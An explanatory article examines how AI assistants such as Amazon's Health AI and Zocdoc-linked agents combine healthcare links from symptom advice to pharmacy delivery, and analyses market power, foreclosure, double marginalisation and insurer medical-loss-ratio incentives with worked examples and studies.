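# End-to-end AI service bundles and the concentration of control over daily life

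## What an end-to-end AI service bundle is

An end-to-end AI service bundle combines an AI assistant with most or all of the services a person needs to get one thing done, such as seeing a doctor or booking a holiday. An AI assistant here means a consumer product that runs on an AI model, answers requests and can act for its user. Assistants used mainly to act for people are usually called agents. Bundles can save users a lot of time and trouble, but they can also let the company behind the assistant decide which clinics, shops and banks its users reach. People disagree about how much power this gives the company.

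### One sore throat, eight links

An adult in the United States who wakes up with a sore throat may need advice on the symptoms, a clinician, an appointment, a consultation, a prescription, the medicine, a way to pay, and someone to contact if the throat is no better in a week. These services make up a service chain, and each one that a separate firm could supply is a link.

| Link | Who supplies it when the links are separate | What changes with one assistant |
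|---|---|---|
| Symptom advice | A search engine, a nurse phone line or a relative | The assistant answers, using medical records if the person allows it |
| Choice of clinician | The person, from an insurer's directory or a friend's tip | The assistant proposes a clinician or a short list |
| Booking | The clinic's receptionist or a scheduling website | The assistant finds the slot |
| Consultation | A doctor or nurse at the clinic | Still a clinician, by message, by video or in person |
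| Prescription | The clinician, who sends it to a pharmacy the patient names | Still the clinician, but the assistant may suggest the pharmacy |
| Dispensing | Usually a pharmacy near home | The bundle's own pharmacy, a partner, or one the person names |
| Payment or insurance claim | The clinic and the pharmacy bill the insurer, and the person pays the rest | A stored card, or a claim that the assistant files |
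| Follow-up | The clinic, if the person rings back | Messages in the same app |

Using separate services is tiresome. Amazon, which sells a health assistant of this kind, says patients face weeks of waiting, repeated paperwork, insurance rules that few people understand, and having to give the same medical history several times. Amazon has a commercial interest in emphasizing these problems, but they are familiar, and most of them arise when one firm hands over to another.

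An assistant that handles the whole chain takes over those handovers. It passes the person's history along with the request, so nobody has to ring the clinic. But each handover also let the person pick someone else, and it meant that a second firm, with its own staff and interests, looked at the case. The person can usually still refuse the next step when the assistant fills it in, though refusing takes effort, whereas choosing used to be a normal part of the errand.

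Joining the links can also remove one of them, such as the insurer. A visit through Amazon's pay-per-visit service costs $29 by message or $49 by video, includes 14 days of follow-up messages, and neither requires nor accepts insurance. That may well be a bargain for a sore throat, but no insurer receives a claim, so the visit bypasses the insurer's directory, negotiated price and review of the bill.

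### Owned, contracted and independent bundles

Two assistants that look the same on a phone can depend on quite different arrangements. These arrangements differ in who can change the terms of a link and whose permission that party needs.

In an owned bundle, one firm owns the assistant, the clinic and the pharmacy. Its managers can raise a price, close a branch or move their own pharmacy to the top of the screen without the agreement of anyone outside the firm. The firm receives the income from every service, so it loses a sale each time a user goes elsewhere.

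A contracted bundle provides the same services through partners that the firm selects. A partner clinic keeps its own staff and its other patients, and can leave when the contract ends. How free it is in practice depends mostly on the share of its patients who come through the assistant. A clinic can turn down a bad offer if that share is one in fifty, but probably not if it is half. The firm's control therefore grows with its share of the partner's business, even if the wording of the contract never changes. The firm also decides who gets a contract, and a clinic without one may not appear on the user's screen.

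An independent assistant works across suppliers that the user chooses. This form has recently become much more common. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for ordinary consumers since the middle of 2026. Expert users were already using agents to compare health insurance plans and register with new doctors. The firm that runs such an assistant controls the shortlist for every kind of purchase, even though it has no clinic or pharmacy of its own to promote. Colville expects a firm with a dominant agent to use that control to charge merchants high commissions and favour partners and advertisers. Colville also says the danger is smaller where users can easily change agents, because a firm that treats them badly will lose them.

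An assistant's independence depends largely on who pays for it. An assistant funded by subscriptions has little reason to prefer one pharmacy to another. If it starts taking commissions from some pharmacies, it moves closer to the contracted form, even if its maker still calls it independent. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

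Suppose a cheaper pharmacy opens across the street from the person with the sore throat. A firm that owns the whole chain of services, including a pharmacy, loses profit if its assistant mentions the new one. A firm with pharmacy partners may have promised them that its assistant won't mention competitors. A firm paid only by its users has good reason to mention the cheaper pharmacy. In each case, the person may see the same message, that the medicine is ready for collection, and be unable to tell which arrangement produced it.

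Actual products mix these forms. Amazon's Health AI assistant, whose wider release The Next Web (2026) reported in March, connects patients to clinicians at One Medical, which Amazon owns. One Medical works with outside hospital systems such as Rush and Cleveland Clinic for specialist care. Patients can renew a prescription through Amazon Pharmacy or any other pharmacy. The product therefore has an owned link, a contracted link and an open one, so it makes more sense to assess control of each link than to give the whole company one label.

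### The vocabulary of competition

A supplier has market power if it can keep charging more, or delivering less, than it could if its customers had good alternatives, without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable. Vertical integration is one firm's ownership of successive stages of a supply chain, as when a clinic buys a pharmacy. If the clinic bought a rival clinic instead, that would be a horizontal merger.

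Vertical integration is different from market power, though people often confuse the two. A firm could own every service from the symptom checker to the pharmacy and still have no market power, if several rivals offered the same services and patients moved freely between them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) similarly notes that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Economists have long held that the cost of coordinating people and departments limits how far a firm can usefully grow. AI agents may lower that cost, and firms could then hold a wider set of capabilities and enter more industries. In one model the paper describes, the economy shifts quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. The model shows how end-to-end bundles could spread, but not whether they would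 leave anyone worse off.

A chokepoint is a link that users or suppliers cannot practically avoid, so whoever controls it can set terms for the rest. No law has to force anyone through the link. It is enough that the alternatives cost too much or take too long. *An apple a day* applied the idea to healthcare in 2021, well before the present assistants. It argued that the big technology platforms, as the patient's first point of contact, could govern the relationship between patients and healthcare providers. Patients might hardly be able to avoid the platforms, and providers might depend on them to reach patients at all. By this argument, the link to watch in the sore-throat chain is the first, symptom advice, although it is the cheapest of the eight and often free.

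Contestability is how easily a rival can enter a market and take customers from the existing supplier. The EU's Digital Markets Act describes it as the ability of firms to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge a dominant platform on the merits of their products. According to the Act, contestability can be weak even where two or more such platforms compete. For example, a new pharmacy may gain little from competition between two closed bundles if neither will list it.

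Foreclosure is conduct that denies rivals the customers, inputs or access they need to compete. An assistant that sends every prescription to its owner's pharmacy denies other pharmacies customers. A large clinic group that refused patients who came through another company's assistant would deny that company an input. Denial of access usually involves the phone, because the maker of its operating system can keep functions for its own agent that outside agents need. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* sets out the duties in EU law that could prevent this, including a duty to give outside agents the same interoperability (ability to work with the phone's hardware and software) as the maker's own agent.

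Two bodies of law come up repeatedly in arguments about bundles. US antitrust law, as summarised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, actual or attempted monopolisation, unfair methods of competition, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *About the Digital Markets Act*, places obligations and prohibitions on large platforms it calls gatekeepers, including a ban on ranking their own services above similar ones from other firms.

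American courts decide what is illegal on the facts of each case, generally after the conduct has begun, while gatekeepers in Europe must follow their list from the start. The list binds only the firms and services that the European Commission has designated. Amazon is one of seven such firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* from May 2026. It is still undecided whether AI assistants need their own designation. The Commission's *DMA Review* of 2026 commits to assessing whether certain AI services should count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the Act.

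### Healthcare firms as platforms

Much of the current concern about bundles grew out of a dispute over American health insurers. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, addressed it in *Remarks on the Platformization of Health care*, delivered at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 12 November 2024. Kanter said the largest healthcare companies now act as insurers, doctor groups and managers of drug benefits all at once. Enforcers used to ask whether a merger was horizontal or vertical, an approach Kanter compared to lining up simple blocks in the video game Tetris. They tended to presume that a vertical merger would lower costs and improve the coordination of care. They gave too little thought to what happens when one company becomes what economists call a multi-sided platform, standing between patients, doctors, pharmacies and employers and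 setting terms for each group.

Kanter named three dangers, the most general of which he called multi-level entry. When clinics and pharmacies are separately owned, a new pharmacy needs only a licence, stock and a counter, because any clinic in town can send it prescriptions. If the clinics belong to companies with their own pharmacies, the newcomer may also need a clinic, and perhaps an insurer to send patients to that clinic. Each level adds cost, and if the newcomer fails at any one of them, the whole attempt fails. An entrant with an independent 50% chance of success at each of three levels would succeed at all three one time in eight.

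Bundling also creates conflicts of interest. A company that treats the sore throat and sells the medicine earns more when the visit ends in a prescription, and even more when its own pharmacy fills it. Kanter expected such conflicts to lead to steering, where a company influences which supplier a patient uses, and self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own services over rivals'.

The remaining danger, regulatory gamesmanship, comes from an American rule that health insurers must spend at least 80 to 85 per cent of premiums on medical care, which caps what they can keep. If an insurer buys a clinic and pays it $50 for a visit that an independent clinic would provide for $40, the extra $10 counts as medical spending but stays inside the group. Kanter feared that a few integrated companies would become a "private single payer", in effect one insurer for everybody, without the public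 scrutiny that a government programme gets.

The speech is uneven as evidence. Kanter cited research in which concentrated healthcare markets had brought higher prices without better quality, and a figure that three integrated companies hold 80 per cent of the drug-benefit business. But Kanter spoke only of allegations that it is "commonplace to hear" when discussing the steering of patients to affiliated pharmacies, the conduct that matters most for bundles. According to NCPA's *Assistant Attorney General targets PBMs in speech* (2024), the pharmacists' trade association had used the title's phrase, "platformization of health care", in an earlier meeting with Kanter. Its members compete with the pharmacies that the integrated companies own, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

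Only part of the argument applies to AI assistants. The premium rule is irrelevant to a $29 visit that the patient pays for directly. The points about multi-level entry and conflicts of interest apply almost unchanged, because they depend on who owns the links, not on insurance. Kanter complained about the same confusing paperwork that Amazon offers to remove, so they agree on what is wrong with separate links but disagree about whether one firm should be the remedy.

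### Three questions to ask of any bundle

Whether a particular bundle has become a chokepoint comes down to three questions.

- Can a user leave? The person with the sore throat should be able to take the records, the prescription and the payment arrangements to another supplier, at a cost in money and bother that an ordinary person would accept.
- Can a rival enter? A new pharmacy, clinic or assistant should be able to win patients by being better or cheaper at its own link, without first having to build the other seven.
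- Can an outsider inspect and correct? Somebody who doesn't work for the operator, such as a regulator or an independent clinician, should be able to find out why the assistant sent this patient to that clinic, and to get a mistake put right. This question matters as well to those who fear gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

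A bundle can do well on one of the three questions and badly on another. A patient may be free to leave a bundle but have nowhere better to go, because no rival has managed to enter the market. Four bundles may compete in a market even though nobody outside the four companies can check how their assistants choose. A bundle that does badly on all three questions may still be cheap, quick and popular for years, because the questions are about what people could do if it became expensive or slow.

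## How far AI assistants now cover a healthcare visit

By late 2026 an adult in the United States could describe a sore throat to an assistant in Amazon's shopping app, message a clinician at One Medical (a medical group Amazon bought in 2023), and have Amazon Pharmacy deliver the medicine. A licensed clinician still had to assess the case and write the prescription. Most other assistants covered fewer of these steps or relied on partners for the later ones.

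*Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compared five products as of 30 April 2026: Amazon's Health AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Microsoft's Copilot Health, and Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Since then, two general assistants, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, have started booking medical appointments through Zocdoc, an American online scheduling company.

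| Link | Products that perform it | Who owns the link | Where a licensed person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom advice | All five health assistants | The company behind each assistant | Not needed for general information; Health AI refers uncertain cases to a clinician |
| Choice of clinician | Health AI, Copilot Health, Gemini, Muse | Amazon for One Medical; directories and Zocdoc for other clinicians | Not needed |
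| Booking | Health AI, Gemini, Muse | Each clinic owns its calendar; Zocdoc connects many of them to assistants | Not needed |
| Consultation | One Medical, through Health AI; any clinic booked through Zocdoc | Amazon, or the clinic | A clinician, always |
| Prescription | Health AI passes on renewal requests | Amazon's medical group, or another clinic | A clinician with the right to prescribe |
| Dispensing | Amazon Pharmacy, or a pharmacy the patient names | Amazon, or the other pharmacy | A pharmacist |
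| Payment or insurance claim | Amazon's pay-per-visit service; Muse can check some deductibles | The patient's insurer, unless the patient pays directly | Not needed for the payment itself |
| Follow-up | One Medical messages; Verily's programme for chronic disease | Amazon, Verily, or the clinic | A clinician, if the treatment changes |

### Advice, navigation and care

ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare mostly give advice. A user connects medical records and data from a phone or watch, and the assistant explains lab results, tracks trends and suggests questions for the next appointment. In April ChatGPT Health was free, while Claude for Healthcare came with Anthropic's paid Pro and Max plans. Athni did not list booking or access to clinicians as a feature of either product.

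Copilot Health added some navigation, meaning help finding the right supplier. Its users could search directories for clinicians by location, insurance and language. Microsoft was still admitting people from a waiting list and planned to charge a subscription fee later.

Verily Me, a free app, went further towards delivering care. Its assistant, Violet, discusses symptoms and when to seek help, and licensed clinicians review users' records and send them recommendations. A separate virtual programme treats long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Like Amazon, Verily has clinicians, but Athni mentioned no pharmacy.

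Amazon and Verily, the two companies with clinicians, marketed their assistants as compliant with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical information. OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Anthropic's consumer product was not fully covered by the law. OpenAI did say that it kept health data in a separate encrypted environment and did not train public models on them. Users who want HIPAA protection therefore have a reason to choose an assistant from a company that also sells care.

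Advice is the part of a healthcare visit where AI assistants face the most competition. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a health suite in March, and PYMNTS's *Amazon, Perplexity and OpenAI Compete to Own the First Click in Healthcare* (2026) described the three companies as claiming different layers of virtual care. A person can ask several assistants about a sore throat in a few minutes, sometimes for free, so none of them looks unavoidable as a source of advice. Their makers differ much more in what they can offer once the user decides to see a clinician.

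### Amazon's chain from symptom to doorstep

Amazon launched Health AI for One Medical members in January 2026 and began extending it to its American website and shopping app in March. Users there don't need a One Medical membership or Prime, Amazon's paid subscription for delivery and other benefits. They can ask general questions without sharing medical records.

To get more personal answers, users can let One Medical fetch their records through health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share patient data. The records can include diagnoses, medicines, test results and clinical notes. Health AI can also see relevant Amazon purchases, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. In Amazon's example, a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season. The assistant considers the patient's asthma, current medicines and past flare-ups, then asks questions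 meant to distinguish a routine cough from something more serious.

If the user needs care, Health AI can open a message or video visit with One Medical or book an in-person visit. It also suggests health products from Amazon's shop when the user asks. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the first-quarter earnings call that the assistant takes these actions with the customer's permission (Amazon, 2026), but asking permission doesn't oblige Amazon to show competing clinics alongside its own.

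One AI agent talks to the patient, some carry out particular tasks, and others review the conversation as it happens and can pass it to a human clinician. Before launch, One Medical's clinical team tested the system on artificial conversations that covered clinical safety, emergencies and legal compliance. Amazon required it to match or beat clinicians on safety-critical decisions. Amazon set that standard and judged the results itself, so the tests are weaker evidence than an outside trial would be.

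Under an introductory offer, eligible Prime members who use Health AI get up to five free message consultations for more than 30 common conditions, including colds, flu, pink eye and urinary tract infections. The consultations usually cost $29 each, so five are worth $145, and members can share them with their household. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* put the number of Prime members at 200 million. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App* called the launch "a bundling story" because it combines Prime, One Medical and the pharmacy in a single offer.

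Messages suit a limited set of complaints. For other primary care, One Medical has, by Athni's count, more than 200 clinics, whose services include annual check-ups, blood tests, vaccines and care for long-term conditions. Membership costs Prime members $99 a year, half the standard price, and includes virtual care at any hour but not scheduled visits. Amazon One Medical bills those to the patient or the patient's insurer and accepts most major plans. Insurers are therefore involved in scheduled visits but not in cheap message visits.

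Amazon has also moved into longer-term treatment. By September, One Medical offered care with GLP-1 drugs, now widely used for weight loss, in 48 states and Washington, D.C. *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States* (Pennic, 2026) lists prices of $39 for a message visit and $59 for a video visit, with same-day delivery from Amazon Pharmacy. Patients often take these drugs for months or years, so one patient could bring the pharmacy a sale every month, compared with at most one sale for a sore throat.

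### What Amazon's growth figures show

In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said that virtual care visits had nearly tripled year on year and that most of them now came through Health AI. It also said that no other major AI assistant enabled care services in this way. Amazon did not report the number of visits, so the growth could have started from a low base.

The figures are also hard to interpret because Amazon started offering free visits in March, which would probably have attracted patients even without an assistant. One Medical's existing patients may also have begun using Health AI simply because it appeared in their app. Even so, within about three months of its first launch the assistant had become the main way into Amazon's virtual care, so a change in how it describes the options would now reach most of those patients.

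Amazon (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that Amazon Pharmacy more than doubled its number of new customers in the first half of 2026, and that same-day prescription deliveries rose nearly fivefold. It also said that automatically applying manufacturers' discounts had saved customers nearly $250 million by the end of July.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can't* (2026) reports from Amazon's third-quarter results that pharmacy customers rose by more than 60% year on year and repeat customers by more than 50%. Three-hour delivery reached more than 350 cities. The rise in repeat customers suggests that people keep using the service after trying it. But these figures cover all of the pharmacy's customers, including people whose own doctors sent prescriptions there, so they don't show how many patients Health AI brought in. That number would show how strongly one service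 leads patients to the next.

### Zocdoc and the partnered route

Google and Meta instead get access to doctors' calendars through Zocdoc. Zocdoc has already connected the clinics, so neither company needs to own a clinic or sign a contract with each one.

A clinic links its calendar to Zocdoc once. Zocdoc works with more than 175 systems for medical records and practice management, so it can see slots open or close as the clinic's staff change the schedule. It offers the free slots to its partners. *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable Across Gemini* (Pennic, 2026) lists Gemini, Amazon's Health AI, the review site Yelp and the insurer Blue Shield of California among these partners. When a patient picks a slot, the booking goes straight into the clinic's schedule.

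Clinics can join Zocdoc for free. They pay a one-time fee when Zocdoc finds them a new patient who books, but nothing when an existing patient books or when someone searches for a clinician by name. A clinic with a full list of existing patients might therefore owe Zocdoc very little, while a new clinic that depends on assistants to find patients would pay a fee for most of them.

The network has grown quickly since the summer. The first step came in August, when booking became available inside the Gemini app (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini*). In October Zocdoc made the first acquisition in its nearly 20-year history, buying Sohar Health, which already ran the insurance eligibility checks on Zocdoc's platform (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc acquires Sohar Health in latest push to scale tech infrastructure*). Zocdoc now owns a second link, though a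 small one, and has more to offer the assistants.

*Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 3 December 2026) describes a service that lets patients book medical appointments through an AI agent. The user tells Muse what is wrong, compares clinicians and open slots, and asks it to book. For some insurers, Muse can also confirm the patient's cover and check how much remains of the deductible, the amount a patient must pay before insurance starts to contribute. Muse was the first agent to use Zocdoc for deductible checks. Users can choose from more than 200,000 clinicians in over 200 specialties, and typical Zocdoc appointments take place within 24 to 72 hours of booking.

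Zocdoc opened its platform more widely to AI agents on 28 October. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reported that Zocdoc's chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called this a "contrarian move", since much of the industry remains wary of agents and some websites try to block them. An agent must register with Zocdoc, which lets the company know which agent made a booking, and must obtain the patient's consent before it books or cancels an appointment. The consent rule protects patients from unwanted appointments, but a patient can agree to a slot without knowing which other clinicians the agent left out.

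Zocdoc said that agent traffic on its platform had by then grown nearly 30-fold since July. It later said that bookings by agents had doubled about every 12 days since early September. If that pace held until the start of December, agent bookings would have grown more than a hundredfold in three months. Growth that fast is only possible from a very small base, so agents may still account for a modest share of Zocdoc's appointments. Muse has made more agent bookings than any other assistant since early October.

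This route makes it easier for a new assistant to enter the market, because a small company can register an agent and offer appointments across the country without building a network of clinics. Clinics benefit too, because one connection makes them bookable in every partner assistant. But both sides now depend on Zocdoc. If most assistants came to use it, a clinic that left over its fees could disappear from several of them at once.

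Amazon owns clinics, but its Health AI assistant can also book patients with outside clinicians through Zocdoc's network. Amazon controls which of these options the assistant shows first. An outside clinic gains little from being in the network if patients rarely see its name.

### Software for clinics and insurers

The same companies sell tools to the organisations on the other side of the conversation. Amazon Connect Health, from the company's cloud division AWS, answers phone calls for hospitals and clinics. In November AWS released four functions for general use, which Pennic (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*, set out:

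- booking and changing appointments, with an insurance check during the call
- prescription renewals and questions about refills
- password resets for the patient's online account
- general information, such as opening hours

A caller proves their identity once and can then move between these tasks. The software follows the hospital's rules about which patients may book which kind of visit. AWS says its agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to hospital staff if it is urgent, the caller is frustrated or the caller asks for a person.

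Early results are good, though they come from AWS, which sells the software. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports AWS's figures for UC San Diego Health, where the software cut about one minute from calls that had averaged four. AWS put the saving at roughly 630 staff hours a week, which implies about 38,000 calls a week at one minute saved per call. The share of callers who gave up before getting an answer fell by 30%.

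A hospital that buys Connect Health keeps its patients, its doctors and its phone number. AWS stresses that the product works with existing phone systems. As a supplier, Amazon has less control than it would if it owned the hospital's booking desk. But a patient who avoids Amazon's health app could still reach Amazon's software by calling an unrelated hospital.

OpenAI is testing computer-use agents on the paperwork between clinics and insurers. These agents operate ordinary software much as an office worker would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reported trials with CVS Health (which owns an insurer and a pharmacy chain), the insurer Cigna, and two makers of AI software for clinicians, Abridge and Ambience. The tasks include referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals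 an insurer requires before it pays for certain treatments.

An agent of this kind can work with old systems that have no connection for outside software, so OpenAI can reach parts of the chain without buying anything there. But filling in a request for approval doesn't give OpenAI control over the decision. Cigna still writes the rules on what it will cover, and could presumably replace OpenAI's agent with another company's if the work were poor.

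### Hospitals, insurance and the right to prescribe

No assistant firm described here controls hospital care. The outside health systems that One Medical relies on for specialists have their own buildings and staff, and most of their patients do not come through Amazon. If the sore throat turned out to be an abscess that needed surgery, Amazon's assistant could help with the referral, but the hospital would decide whether to operate and would perform the surgery.

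AI assistants also have little control over insurance. An assistant can check a patient's cover or offer a visit cheap enough to pay for without insurance, but few people could pay for surgery that way. For expensive care, the insurer's list of approved hospitals may matter more than the assistant's recommendations. Established healthcare groups such as UnitedHealth, which owns both a large insurer and the Optum clinics, are much further ahead in this area.

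States license individual clinicians to prescribe. Amazon can choose which clinicians work with its Health AI assistant and how patients reach them, but it can't license them, and the assistant has no licence of its own. Amazon says the assistant is not intended for diagnosis or treatment without a clinician's support.

Clinicians may remain part of a healthcare visit because someone must be accountable, rather than because AI lacks the technical ability. Athni notes that Microsoft's research system MAI-DxO reached 80% accuracy on complex diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for experienced physicians. Difficult published cases are a poor guide to everyday practice, however. Law and professional rules require someone to answer for a prescription if it causes harm, and governments can change those requirements.

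In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot of such a change. Software from the start-up Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors had checked an initial batch. Renewing a familiar medicine is a much narrower task than deciding whether a new patient needs an antibiotic. If states also let software make that decision, a company with an AI assistant and a pharmacy could treat a sore throat without a clinic.

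## What joining the links saves, and who keeps the savings

A firm that joins the links of a healthcare visit can save patients time, and it can sometimes charge less than separate firms would. How much of the saving reaches patients depends mostly on competition and on how the firm earns its money. American hospitals and insurers have been buying other links for years, and research on how this affects prices and care has found mixed results. Long-established systems such as Kaiser Permanente score well on quality, but insurers that bought clinics more recently have not clearly made care cheaper.

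### Less work at each handover

Transaction costs are the time and money people spend finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work. If someone with a sore throat spends 45 minutes on searching, forms and phone calls, and values their time at $20 an hour, these costs come to $15, about half the price of a $29 message visit.

Shared records can save money as well as time, because a clinician who can see yesterday's throat swab result does not need to order another. *The Effect of Hospital‐Physician Vertical Integration on Utilization‐Driven Changes in Healthcare Spending* lists shared electronic records and common treatment guidelines among the ways joint ownership could cut unnecessary care. It also says spending might rise, because a larger system can bargain for higher prices and its doctors can refer more patients to one another.

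Having one party answerable for the result also helps. When a prescription goes missing between two firms, the clinic may say it sent the prescription and the pharmacy may say it never arrived, leaving the patient to carry messages between them. A firm that runs both has nobody else to blame, and it has more to lose, because an annoyed patient may stop using both its clinic and its pharmacy if they have somewhere else to go.

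Most of these savings don't require common ownership. Zocdoc passes bookings to clinics it doesn't own, and an independent assistant could carry a patient's records from any clinic to any pharmacy. Common ownership helps most when separate firms can't agree on who should pay to connect their systems or who should fix a mistake.

### Two mark-ups or one

Joint ownership can also lower prices, and the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot explained why in 1838. He imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to makers of brass, who needed both. Each monopolist adds a mark-up without considering how it affects the other's sales, so together they charge more than a single owner would. A closely related problem, in which successive firms in a supply chain each add a mark-up, is called double marginalisation.

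Suppose a town has one clinic and one pharmacy, neither has any costs, and every patient needs both. The clinic charges c dollars for a visit and the pharmacy charges m dollars for medicine, so a patient pays P = c + m in total. At that price, Q = 100 − P patients buy both each week.

The clinic's profit is c × (100 − c − m). For any given m, this is highest when 100 − 2c − m = 0, which means c = (100 − m)/2. The pharmacy faces the same problem, so it chooses m = (100 − c)/2. Both equations hold only when c and m are each 33.3. The total price is then $66.7, and 33.3 patients buy.

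A single owner of both links would maximise P × (100 − P) by charging $50, and 50 patients would buy. Total profit rises from $2,222 to $2,500. Consumer surplus, the difference between what patients are willing to pay and what they do pay, is ½ × (100 − P) × Q. It rises from $556 to $1,250, so patients receive about 70% of the combined gain.

The separate firms could have had some of this gain, but neither has a reason to cut its price first. If the clinic cuts its price by $1 from $33.3, it loses $1 of profit, while the pharmacy gains $33 from the extra patient. A single owner bears the loss and receives the gain, so it makes the cut.

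| Who supplies the two links | Total price | Visits | Total profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolies that each charge the patient | $66.7 | 33.3 | $2,222 | $556 |
| Two monopolies, one of which buys from the other and resells | $75 | 25 | $1,875 | $313 |
| One owner of both links | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| One monopoly and one competitive link | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
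| Two competitive links | $0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 |

The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer. With n separate monopolies the total price is 100n/(n + 1), so eight of them would charge about $89 in total and serve only 11 patients, while a single owner of all eight links would still charge $50.

But the gain from joint ownership disappears if one link is already competitive. Suppose several pharmacies compete until medicine sells at cost, which is zero in this example. The clinic then charges $50 without owning a pharmacy, and buying one would change nothing. Competition in both links would do far more for patients than a merger, as the last row of the table shows.

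A contract can achieve the same result. The clinic could pay the pharmacy a fixed weekly fee in return for medicine at cost. The clinic would then charge patients $50 and collect the whole $2,500. Any fee between $1,111 and $1,389 would leave both firms better off than before. Such contracts can be hard to negotiate, especially if each side hides its costs from the other.

Treatment for an ordinary sore throat probably has few stacked mark-ups to remove, because most towns of any size have more than one pharmacy and many firms make common antibiotics. There is more to remove when a drug is patented or a county has only one hospital. An insured patient who pays a flat $20 for every visit won't notice a lower price, and benefits only if the insurer passes the saving on through a lower premium.

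The same arithmetic shows roughly who keeps the savings in time. Suppose the single owner introduces an assistant that spares every patient $10 worth of trouble. Patients will now pay up to $10 more, so demand becomes Q = 110 − P and the owner's best price rises to $55. Patients pay $5 more and avoid $10 of trouble, so the firm keeps half the benefit. If several bundles offered the same convenience at the same cost, competition would leave patients with nearly all of the benefit.

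### The medical loss ratio rule

Much of the research on integrated healthcare firms concerns the premium rule behind Kanter's worry about regulatory gamesmanship. The rule sets a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premiums an insurer spends on medical care and on improving its quality. The 2010 Affordable Care Act sets the minimum at 80% for insurance sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for large employers. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference. In 2025, 5.1 million people with individual insurance received refunds averaging $233, according to *Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* (Hua and Cho, 2026).

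An 85% minimum also applies to Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private plans to cover people in Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for those over 65. Plans that miss the minimum refund the government instead of their members. A plan that misses it for three or more years in a row can lose the right to enrol new members, according to AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026).

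Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2017) emphasised in *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* that the rule limits profit as a percentage of premiums, not in dollars. An insurer that may keep 15% of premiums keeps $15 from a $100 premium but $18 from a $120 one, so it can gain when medical costs rise. In a later draft, Cicala and colleagues reported that the rule had not affected premiums.

The refunds give an insurer a reason to overpay its own clinics, as Kanter feared. Suppose it collects $100 million in premiums under the 85% minimum and spends $80 million on care, half of it at its own clinics. It owes $5 million in refunds. If its clinics raise their prices by 12.5% without providing more care, the insurer pays them $45 million instead of $40 million, and its total spending on care reaches $85 million. It then owes no refunds, and its parent company keeps the $5 million in its clinic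 business.

Transactions within UnitedHealth Group grew from $58.5 billion to $136.4 billion in five years, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bailit Health that Becker's Payer Issues' *Viewpoint* summarised in 2025. The scale of these transactions shows how much room the company has to adjust internal prices, but not whether it has done so.

Regulators could compare internal prices with those that unrelated firms charge each other, as tax authorities already do with multinational companies. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules* recommended this for Medicare Advantage. The government already publishes what it pays doctors and hospitals under traditional Medicare, and private Medicare plans usually pay similar amounts, so regulators could use those rates as a benchmark. The paper predicted more difficulty with companies that manage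 drug benefits, because their prices are much more complicated.

### What UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's doctors

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, and Optum, which has ties to about 90,000 doctors. Only around 10,000 of them are employees. The rest have some other financial arrangement with the company, Brown University researcher Dan Arnold said on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* (2025).

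*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) used price lists that insurers must now publish to compare UnitedHealthcare's prices in 2024 with those of three other large insurers, Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield. The sample contained 385,434 prices for 14 medical services at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers*.

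UnitedHealthcare paid more than these rivals at both kinds of practice, by 62% at Optum practices and 38% elsewhere, according to Healthcare Dive. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives 1.17, or the 17% premium for Optum that is the study's main result. The comparison with other insurers matters because Optum's practices might be expensive for everybody, for example if they were mostly in costly cities. In markets where UnitedHealthcare held at least a 25% share, the premium was 61%.

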